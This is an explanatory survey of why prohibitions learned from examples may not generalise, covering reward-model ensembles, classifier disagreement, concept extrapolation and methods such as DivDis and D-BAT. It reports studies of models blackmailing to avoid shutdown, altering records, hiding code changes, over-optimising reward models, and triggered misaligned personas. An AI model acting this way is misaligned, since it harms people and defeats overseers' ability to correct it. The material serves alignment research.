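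The evaluator had learned from the same preferences as the reward models, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models using PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on the preference data. Single reward models again did worse than ensembles. Ensembles from different pretraining runs were significantly better than the other methods at selecting summaries, but the two types of ensemble did not differ significantly at selecting replies. PaLM 2's ratings also showed more over-optimisation under RLHF than the first evaluator's had.

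### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which RLHF distorted answers even when it used an ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs. On the assistant task, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its individual members. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

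Only some of these distortions were visible in the training labels. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and RLHF greatly amplified those preferences. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies, so the labels showed no visible preference for them. Their later success must come from how the reward models extrapolated, or from some property of lists that the labels did reward.

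An ensemble indicates uncertainty only where its members' predictions differ. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that these predictions tend to differ near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that the members may extrapolate in the same way far from the training data, where optimisation can push a language model's outputs.

Afrin and Shihab prove that developers cannot detect a shared error of this kind from the scores alone. They treat each score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a constant for the prompt, and an error that varies with the answer. If every reward model overrates lists by two points, the scores are exactly the same as they would be if lists were two points better and the scores had no error. Disagreement is zero in both cases, so a developer needs some other measure of quality to tell them apart.

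One stronger judge is not enough for that purpose, because random noise in its ratings looks the same as an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two judges with independent errors can correct for the noise. The judges should be of different kinds, such as an exact checking program and a separately trained model.

They also limit how much a search over answers can exploit the remaining error. If the errors have no heavier tails than a bell curve, the expected overestimate for the highest-scoring of K answers is at most √(2V ln K), apart from the prompt's constant. Going from 16 answers to 64 raises this bound by about 22%. But the bound assumes that V still describes the errors among the answers being searched, which may stop being true as a language model is optimised further.

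### How much the base model decides

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that reward models also vary with the pretrained model they are built on, a source of variation that changing the random seed does not reveal. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama language models with others built on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preferences, the Gemma model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

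Ten leading reward models showed the same tendency across 54 versions of the question. Those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The effect was medium-sized. The same difference appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words before any reward training.

The group trained its own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether preference data would remove the difference. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs that varied the amount of data, roughly 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce it substantially. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000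 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved part of the base model.

The evidence is about very short answers, which people rarely compare in ordinary preference data, so it does not measure how often the models would disagree about a typical reply. It does suggest a bias that changing the fine-tuning seed would not reveal, because reward models fine-tuned from the same copy of Gemma might all rank "Love" first.

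*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias. Reward models rank text from their own base model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the comparison separates models by training data.

Variation also remains when reward models share nearly all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma and differ only in their output heads, which were trained separately. On four test sets, the average variance of their scores for the same answer was above 4. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the variance comes from constants that shift all of a model's scores for a prompt equally and so don't affect which answer wins.

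A small amount of narrow data can also broadly change a reward model's judgments. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) compares 8-billion-parameter reward models with language models trained on the same 1,000 preference pairs. The reward models shifted much further towards preferring harmful answers. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model scores answers directly, while the language models' preferences were inferred from the probabilities they assigned to each answer.

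### Classifiers that disagree about individual posts

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, ran the retraining test on classifiers that label posts as toxic or not. They fine-tuned one language model 40 times on ToxiGen, a data set of mostly implicit hate speech, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 copies whose performance was statistically close to that of a leading public classifier. They also trained 20 copies of a second model on another data set, Jigsaw, and kept 16.

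They measured the share of posts that at least two copies label differently, which they call arbitrariness, and the average rate at which two copies disagree.

| Test posts | ToxiGen copies: any conflict | ToxiGen copies: average pair | Jigsaw copies: any conflict | Jigsaw copies: average pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
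| Social Bias Frames | 34.4% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.4% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

The first measure can't fall as researchers add copies, because a post counts if even one copy disagrees with the rest. With only two copies, it would be about 8.3% instead of 34.2%. Gomez and colleagues calculate that an average contested post splits the copies about 86% to 14%, or 30 to 5. That is less random than the comparison they draw, to a judge who decides by tossing a coin, since a fair coin would split the copies about evenly. When a platform removes someone's post, the choice of seed may still have determined the decision.

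The copies trained on ToxiGen disagreed almost as often on ToxiGen's own test posts as on posts from the other three collections. The leading public classifier got 83.4% of the ToxiGen posts right but only 58% to 68% of the others. If the retrained copies had similar accuracy, they shared most of their errors on the other collections, and counting conflicting labels would miss most of those errors. Two classifiers that were each wrong on 42% of posts, independently of each other, would disagree on 49% of posts, whereas these copies disagreed on 8.4% of DynaHate.

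Newer studies mostly compare different moderation systems, which disagree far more than retrained copies of one system do. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on over 1.3 million artificial sentences. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Part of this gap may come from different scales, since a score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing in both systems.

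Cohen's κ measures agreement between labels, corrected for chance. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds values below 0.20 for most pairs among four harm classifiers. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety judges agreed more, with values from 0.47 to 0.66, and their averages over many answers generally showed the same trends. These systems differ in training data, definitions and thresholds, and the comparisons do not control for accuracy. The results show that a platform's choice of system matters, but they do not show that the training labels left the concept undecided.

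A language model that labels posts from a prompt can also change its labels without retraining. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), two Claude models changed 2.4% and 2.5% of their toxicity labels when run a second time with identical settings. Researchers comparing such labellers have to subtract this noise before attributing a difference to training.

### Disagreement among human raters

People also disagree about what is toxic, and retraining cannot settle such cases. In the Bradley–Terry model, if 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Every well-fitted copy would give the same gap, even though people are divided. Conversely, retrained copies might give very different scores to an answer that all the raters agree is harmful.

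Disagreement between annotators and disagreement between copies of a classifier are connected in practice. If a classifier gives a contested post a 51% chance of being toxic, a tiny change in its weights can reverse the label. Gomez and colleagues found that copies disagreed more on posts that had divided the annotators. But the copies also disagreed on posts that every annotator had labelled the same way, so disagreement between annotators cannot explain all of it.

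*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain posts on the border between "hateful" and "merely offensive". Annotators had marked the words that led to their decisions. In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words marked by both people made up at least 30% of the words marked by either. They had apparently noticed much the same evidence but drawn the line in different places. Training on the majority label, the full distribution of labels, or each annotator's labels separately did not restore accuracy on these posts, though one of the methods produced a classifier that was suitably uncertain about them. *The Gray Area* (2026) likewise finds that posts on which Reddit's moderators disagree are harder for models.

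If the raters disagree, a developer can decide whose judgment should count or write a more precise rule. If the raters agree but the copies do not, labels for the contested kind of post would help directly.

Classifiers can also agree with each other against the raters. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four language models used as hate-speech classifiers all got the same item wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If each model were wrong on one item in ten, all four would be wrong together on about one item in 1,000, rather than one in 10,000. The shared failures were concentrated in abuse aimed at individuals, which the models tended to count as hate speech and the benchmark did not. These are errors only if the developer meant the benchmark's definition of hate speech.

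## What follows for a prohibition learned from examples

A developer who teaches an AI system a prohibition from labelled cases needs it to cover actions that nobody labelled. The experiments on classifiers and reward models suggest a reason to doubt that it will.

1. The labelled examples come from situations that people already know.
2. In those situations, several candidate concepts give every example the same label.
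3. New technology, or a changed picture of the world, produces actions on which those concepts disagree.
4. Nothing in training chose between the concepts.
5. Therefore, whether the prohibition covers the new actions depends on the system's inductive bias, or on chance.

In the intrusion example, the developer gathered the labelled cases before anybody could buy a device that tracks people through a wall. Crossing, lack of permission and exposure always went together in those cases. Using the device exposes people without their permission but involves no crossing, so whether the system will use it depends on which concept it learned.

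The fourth premise is stronger than the second. The labels may fit several concepts, but a language model also learns from its pretraining text and from any rules the developer writes down. The main dispute is whether those other sources determine which concept the model learns.

### How well the evidence supports the premises

Developers can also train a system on cases that have not happened. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends generating scenarios about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the system's weights out of its developer's control. It compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the examples all have three to five tines, the network is quite likely to misclassify a fork with two or six. The remedy is to add such edge cases and decide how the system should classify them. In the intrusion example, the developer could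 invent a neighbour who listens through a party wall with a glass. This case has the same combination of features as the radio device, so under a rule based on those features, labelling one would determine the label of the other. But to think of the case, the developer would first have to suspect that exposure can happen without crossing.

The complete correlation in the second premise is an assumption, and a real collection of examples would probably include a few exceptions, such as a voyeur who never leaves the street. McCoy and colleagues found that copies of BERT generalized in widely different ways after training on ordinary natural sentences, which suggests that a few exceptions may not be enough to determine which concept a model learns.

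History supports the third premise. In 1928 the US Supreme Court decided that federal agents who tapped suspects' telephone lines from outside their homes had not conducted a search, because they had not entered the property. The Court abandoned this reasoning in 1967. The telephone had made it much easier to overhear private conversations from a distance, so a rule about entry and a rule about privacy began to give different results.

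The seed experiments support the conclusion for predictors that label one input at a time. Extending it to agents, which act over many steps and may reason in words about their options, rests partly on analogy. Some direct evidence comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end could earn the same reward by seeking either the coin or the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the end.

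*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 language models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests where an AI agent at a company learns that someone plans to shut it down. The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training used conversations without tools, and in unfamiliar settings the models seemed to fall back on what their pretraining text suggested about how AI systems behave. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to the training conversations improved behaviour on the tests slightly but significantly, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

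This is close to the argument's conclusion, because bias from pretraining filled a gap that the examples left. But blackmail is clearly wrong under almost any concept of wrongdoing. The tests show that trained restraint can fail to carry over to a new setting, which is a different failure from interpreting an ambiguous prohibition in an unintended way.

### How planning adds to the risk

A classifier labels whatever inputs it receives, but a planner searches through possible actions, and its search can turn up cases that would otherwise be rare. Suppose two concepts disagree on 1% of possible plans. If a planner considers n independent candidates, the probability that at least one of them is disputed is

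1 − 0.99ⁿ.

For 10 candidates this is about 10%, for 100 it is 63%, and for 500 it is over 99%.

Finding a disputed plan does no harm unless the planner chooses it. If the planner chose at random among its candidates, it would still choose a disputed plan only 1% of the time. The planner is more likely to choose a disputed plan if the plan avoids a burden of complying with the prohibition. For example, suppose a delivery firm asks the AI system to find out when people are at home. Asking every household takes days, while the radio device takes minutes. If the system has learned that intrusion means crossing a boundary, using the device breaks no rule that the system applies.

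The size of this effect depends on how much value a plan loses by complying. Suppose the plans' values follow a bell curve before that loss is subtracted, and only the disputed 1% avoid the loss. With 100 independent candidates, a disputed plan comes out best in about 8% of searches if the loss equals one standard deviation, and in about 27% if it equals two. As the loss grows further, the figure approaches 63%, because the planner then picks a disputed plan whenever it finds one.

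This selection favours only errors that make the prohibition too loose. If the learned prohibition is too strict, the planner discards some acceptable plans and loses their value, but does nothing the developer meant to forbid. Two predictors with the same error rate on randomly chosen plans can therefore differ greatly in how often they lead a planner to break the intended rule.

Real candidate plans are rarely independent. A hundred variations on one idea may all be disputed or all be uncontroversial, in which case the chance of finding a disputed plan stays near 1%. But a search for savings could reach the disputed plans much sooner than random sampling. The calculation shows how a small disagreement can become important, but it does not estimate how often real agents break a prohibition.

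### Model splintering

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when the features on which someone based a goal break down. He explains it in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. In one of his examples, an AI system earns reward for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, but not for pictures of unsmiling people marked "sad". The expression and the word always agree until the system becomes able to change the text. It can then put "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person, and the original examples do not determine whether that picture deserves a reward.

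Concepts can also splinter when the world stays the same but the system learns something new about it. Suppose it discovers that ordinary Wi-Fi signals already carry traces of how people move about their homes. Nearly every household with a router exposes its private life if exposure means that information reaches the street, but hardly any does if exposure means that somebody extracts the information. The labelled cases did not separate these two meanings, because in all of them information became available only when a person looked.

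Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* describes it as the skill of extending a concept safely from a narrow training situation to a more general one. In the interview, he places all such extensions on a continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the basic picture of the world that can make it unclear how to keep using a concept. A concept may have one natural successor, as the older concept of energy did after the theory of relativity, or several. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people feel heat.

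Stuart Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution* applies this to values. He imagines an AI system that runs a company and has learned to raise its share price from examples of good and bad decisions. The system has the company make partly sentient teddy bears, grown in part from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans further production and the company closes, but the shareholders now own rare and useful companions that raise their social status, as the system had planned.

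Two concepts have splintered here. One is benefit to shareholders, which the system has separated from the share price. People could still judge it by comparing the value of the teddies with the loss on the shares. The other is the morality of making the teddies, which few people have considered. Armstrong expects readers to want more information before judging the scenario. They can draw on their views on pets, servants and the use of human tissue, but their verdict may depend on which comparison they think of first.

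He concludes that human values are underdefined in new cases. People can reasonably extend them in more than one way, but many other extensions would be plainly wrong. Existing ideas about privacy give little support to the claim that using the radio device to watch a family through a wall is harmless because the wall is intact. It is less clear from those ideas whether a fire brigade may use the device to look for people in a building when there is only a faint smell of smoke.

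Armstrong thinks that people's extrapolations are seldom disastrous, and that an aligned AI system would need to extrapolate in a similar way. In the interview he cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success. He offers examples rather than a systematic comparison, and he acknowledges that people sometimes extend their values towards evil. He also points out that a capable system would face such questions even if its main plan were sound, because its plans would have strange side effects. Preventing each one would involve some trade-off, so the system would have to judge which were worth preventing.

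### Open texture

Armstrong denies that human values have a true essence for AI developers to discover. An older philosophical view implies that there may be no fact about whether a concept covers a new case until somebody decides. Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that most empirical concepts have an open texture, meaning that no definition settles every possible case. He imagined an animal that seems to be a cat but later grows gigantic or comes back to life. The usual rules for applying "cat" don't settle what to call it, and a more careful definition would leave other strange cases open.

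H. L. A. Hart applied this idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car. Hart argued that the rule's makers may have had no definite aim for cases they never considered. Whoever decides whether the rule covers the toy car has to weigh the quiet of the park against the children's enjoyment, and that decision makes the rule more definite.

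If Hart's account is right about the radio device, the question of what the developer meant may have no answer. The earlier calculations assumed that the developer meant crossing, permission or exposure, and counted errors against that meaning. A developer who had never thought of seeing through walls might not have meant any one of the three. In that case, inductive bias could not produce a wrong answer about the concept's existing boundary, but it would still determine whether the prohibition covered the device, a choice that properly belonged to the developer or to the people on the other side of the wall.

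A real case was similar to that of the radio device. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house from a public street to detect the heat of lamps for growing cannabis. The US Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that this was a search. The judges disagreed despite having the same constitution and precedents before them, but the law may still have determined an answer that four of them got wrong. The majority left open whether its rule would still apply once the general public used such technology.

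Armstrong's and Hart's views differ in practice on who may settle a new case. If extending a concept well is a skill, an AI system with that skill could reasonably do it alone. But if it is partly a decision, even a very skilled system would need the authority to make it. On either view, more labels for burglars and couriers would not resolve the case of the device.

### Training with stated principles

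Critics of the argument have a good reply in the case of language models. A modern model is trained on text about burglary, wiretaps, privacy law and thermal cameras, so its concepts do not come from a handful of labels. The earlier evidence on convergence suggests that it may share some of these concepts with other models and with people. Its developer can also give it a written rule with reasons. This additional information could determine which concept the model learns when several fit the labels equally well, which would make the fourth premise false.

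In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show that one sentence can do this. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. In another run, they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing. The model replied in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to capitalise, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

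The training answers were identical in every run, and the two traits were completely correlated. The researchers suggest that the instruction made one trait less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to adopt that trait in general. The method works only if the instruction describes the right trait. In a separate experiment with code, an instruction that resembled an effective one but did not mention the unwanted behaviour did not help.

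A stated purpose can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then showed emergent misalignment, a broad pattern of harmful behaviour on unrelated questions that included praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that malicious intent was no longer needed to explain the assistant's answers.

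Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) and found that the stated purpose had hidden part of the problem. They asked open-ended questions, first in their usual form and then with wording or formatting that resembled the training data. The table includes two other remedies they tested.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, form resembling training |
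|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, secure code | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for an educational purpose | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary conversations | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |

The effect of the educational purpose varied between models. After the same training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even when the questions resembled the training data. In GPT-4.1, the stated purpose changed the model's default behaviour, but the model still behaved harmfully in some contexts, which a developer who tested only the usual questions would have missed.

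Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested how written principles affect what a model learns from deliberately ambiguous examples. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by valuing affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Each effect was weaker in copies trained on the documents but not on the conversations.

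The group also tried the method on agents in tests like the blackmail scenario, where an agent must accept being replaced to avoid doing harm. Training on documents about the principles and then on demonstrations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut the rates only to 48% and 14%. The advantage may shrink with more data, because the demonstrations with reasoning eventually did about as well on Qwen3-32B.

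Kutasov and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests, but harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well, although these conversations were much less like the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

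These comparisons do not fully separate the effect of principles from the effect of examples. A response that explains its reasons is still an example, and the improved responses may have differed in other ways. Examples alone can also work well. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic conversations worked outside the training distribution. Good results on one set of tests also do not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has since found other failures in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

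The cheese experiment is the closest of these to the intrusion example. It makes the fourth premise hard to defend for language models in general, because a developer can choose between concepts that fit the same labels by explaining the labels. But the experiment measured average preferences for two broad values, not whether an agent respects a prohibition when two narrow readings of it conflict.

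### What a written rule fixes

Suppose the developer writes that intrusion means exposing people's private life without their permission. Of the 64 rules that fit the original labels, only one matches this definition, and it forbids the radio device. If the AI system applies the definition correctly, that one sentence narrows down the possible rules more than any number of additional examples of burglars and couriers could.

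The definition still relies on the words "permission" and "private life", and the system learned those concepts from examples too. A landlord might agree to the use of the device without the tenants knowing about it, or one of two residents might agree while the other objects. A resident might also have accepted the terms of a phone app that mention motion sensing on page 40. Plausible readings of "permission" now disagree, as those of "intrusion" did before. The developer can define permission, but the definition will contain further general words. Hart made the same point about rules for interpreting laws, which cannot remove all uncertainty because they need interpretation themselves.

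Written rules are still useful despite the regress. Pretraining separates crossing from permission far better than the original labels do, and each clarification can leave fewer disputed cases than the last. The remaining cases depend on how the model has learned the words, and an unclear word may again let a planner choose a reading that is easier to satisfy.

Li and colleagues observed something like this. Some models trained on a list of bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. The researchers compared two ways of expanding the list without changing its five core rules.

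| Written principles | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations of their purpose | 2% | 0% |

Explanations worked better than subrules of the same total length, perhaps because a purpose can apply to cases that no subrule mentions. But purposes can also conflict, or one purpose can turn out to be several. A rule about private space might protect people's control over information, their safety or their property, and the device affects each differently.

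General principles involve a similar trade-off. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an early comparison by the developers of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model with feedback based on written principles. A model trained on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity, detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave developers better control over the behaviour those principles covered. Anthropic found that when principles conflicted and the text didn't rank them, models resolved the conflict in many different ways.

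Some researchers train models directly to apply rules. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a random selection of principles, so that the model practises reasoning about rules instead of learning one fixed set. It then tests the model on principles absent from training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards models when their stated principles match their behaviour, and reports that the match also improves for principles not used in training. A closer match could help a developer discover that a system reads "intrusion" as crossing a boundary. But a system that consistently stated and followed that reading would also score well, so the match is not evidence that the reading is the intended one.

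A sentence can even affect a model in ways that its meaning does not explain. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler without that instruction, but nearly always did with it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the persona at substantial rates, although it means the opposite. When the instruction was to be funny while roleplaying, the rate was 0% in some training runs and as high as 90% in others.

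*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on Qwen2.5 models. Prompts tended to bring back a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity in wording or meaning did, though the evidence is correlational. The fine-tuning was unusual, and with a different training instruction the Hitler persona returned only for prompts very close to the original, so the experiments do not show that ordinary written prohibitions often backfire. They still give developers a reason to test a written rule on cases where its possible interpretations give different answers, even if the model can explain the rule correctly.

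## Training several models to disagree where the data are silent

A developer can label a disputed case only after thinking of it. Several research groups have tried to automate the search for such cases by training a set of predictors that agree on the labelled data but disagree on other inputs.

These methods usually need labelled source data, such as the burglars and couriers, and unlabelled target data from the situations in which the developer expects to use the system. Training fits every predictor to the source labels and rewards the predictors for disagreeing on the target inputs. If the target data include the radio device, one predictor may learn to forbid it and another to permit it, and a person can then decide which is right.

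*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Unlabelled X-rays of untreated patients don't show which feature is right, but they can help to separate a classifier that relies on the drain from one that relies on the lung, because the two will give different answers on these X-rays.

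Unlabelled inputs also make the search more manageable. The near-optimal set may contain infinitely many functions, but with two possible labels they can produce at most 2ⁿ different sets of answers on n target inputs. Lee and colleagues treat predictors that give the same answers on all n inputs as equivalent, even if they differ on other inputs.

Rejectron uses the rival classifier it finds only to decide when to abstain, whereas these methods keep each rival as a candidate for what the developer meant.

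### Why an ordinary ensemble can miss a concept

The simplest way to get several predictors is to train the same network with different seeds. This may be enough when training doesn't strongly favor one rule, as with the copies of BERT that scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps. It works much less well when training does strongly favor one. In the linear model of intrusion, about 2% of runs permit the radio device if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. An ensemble of five such runs has about a 90% chance of forbidding the device unanimously, and a developer would need about 35 runs for a 50% chance that at least one permits it.

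Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, found a bias toward simple features so strong that changing the random seed had no useful effect. They made images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the training images, any one block was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds and tested them on images in which only one block still matched the label. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the best network's accuracy on each test, averaged over five repetitions.

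| Block that still matches the label | 32 networks, different seeds | 32 networks, gradient penalty | Trained with only this block informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Object | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

All the networks in the ordinary ensemble relied on the digit, although the last column shows that the same architecture could learn from any of the blocks. Reward models trained with different seeds can likewise share an error, such as overrating responses that contain lists.

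The third column shows the remedy that Teney and colleagues propose, which is a forerunner of the methods that use target data. It compares the predictors' input gradients, which measure how much a predictor's score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. The training loss is

Σᵢ Rᵢ + λ Σ ∇gᵢ(h)·∇gⱼ(h),

where Rᵢ is the classification error of predictor i, and the second sum covers all pairs of predictors and all training inputs h. The dot product is large when two predictors are sensitive to the same parts of the input. All the predictors have to give the right answers at the training points, but if their gradients differ there, their answers move apart as inputs become less like the training data.

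In the linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights. Two copies with weights of 1/3 for every feature have a dot product of 1/3. A predictor that uses only crossing and one that uses only lack of permission have a dot product of 0, so the penalty is lower for that pair. But the penalty is even lower for some strange pairs. Weights of −1, 1 and 1 also fit the labels, and their dot product with the crossing-only weights is −1. This rule counts crossing a boundary in an act's favour, so encouraging differences does not by itself produce concepts a person would recognise.

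The gradient penalty needs no target inputs. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, the three methods described next, do need them, and compare the predictions themselves.

### DivDis

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses a network with one shared body and several output layers, called heads, that each make their own predictions.

1. Draw a batch of labelled source inputs and a batch of unlabelled target inputs.
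2. Calculate each head's error on the source labels.
3. For every pair of heads, measure how much one head's predictions on the target batch reveal about the other's.
4. For every head, compare the shares of the target batch that it assigns to each label with the shares that the developer expects.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce a weighted sum of these quantities.

The loss is

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

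L_xent is the usual classification loss on source data. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, and the middle sum covers all pairs of heads. With ŷᵢ for the prediction of head i,

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ)).

This Kullback–Leibler divergence compares how often each combination of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads answered independently. If two heads each forbid half of the target scenes, their mutual information depends on how often they disagree.

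| Share of target scenes on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Lee and colleagues penalise total disagreement between heads as heavily as total agreement. They aim for independence because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on the target data relies on exactly the same features.

The last term, L_reg = KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)), guards against a trivial solution in which one head permits every target scene. Such a head would have zero mutual information with the others because its answer never varies, and it might still classify the source data correctly by treating target scenes as a separate kind of input. The developer therefore chooses an expected distribution of labels p(y), often the one in the source data, and the term penalises heads whose predictions depart from it. In the group's experiments,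 the results were not very sensitive to this choice.

The first test of DivDis used points in a plane. The labelled points came from two opposite quadrants and the target points from all four, so the labels did not determine the answers in the other two. Two heads first learned to fit the labelled points, then diverged until they relied on different features. With 20 heads, the straight boundaries covered the range that the labels allowed. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one, mainly because the network also has to process the target batch.

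### D-BAT

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) train separate models one after another instead of training several heads together. Their method, D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training), has the following steps.

1. Train a model h₁ on the labelled data in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Train another model h₂ on the same labels, but add a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on the target inputs.
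3. To enlarge the ensemble, train each further model with a penalty for agreeing with any of the earlier ones.

For two labels, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of "forbid" that the two models assign to a target input x. The penalty is

A(x) = −ln(p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂).

The expression in the outer brackets is the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its answer independently. The penalty is 1.71 if both models give "forbid" a probability of 0.9, but only 0.20 if h₂ gives it 0.1 instead. A weight α determines how much the penalty counts relative to errors on the labelled data. The group also tried training both models at once, but found this unstable.

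The method comes from a worst-case argument. If some predictor is right on both the source and the target data, it is one of the predictors that fit the source data, so the target error of h₁ cannot exceed the largest disagreement on the target data between h₁ and any predictor that fits the source data. Training h₂ is an attempt to find that largest disagreement. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues also depends on disagreement, but it covers every pair of hypotheses in the class, including many that the source labels rule out.

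Pagliardini and colleagues also prove a result for a simple case with two yes/no features that always match the label in training. If h₁ uses only one of the features, and the target data contain the features in other combinations, h₂ will use only the other feature. If the features always agreed in the target data too, training h₂ to disagree with h₁ would not push it toward the other feature.

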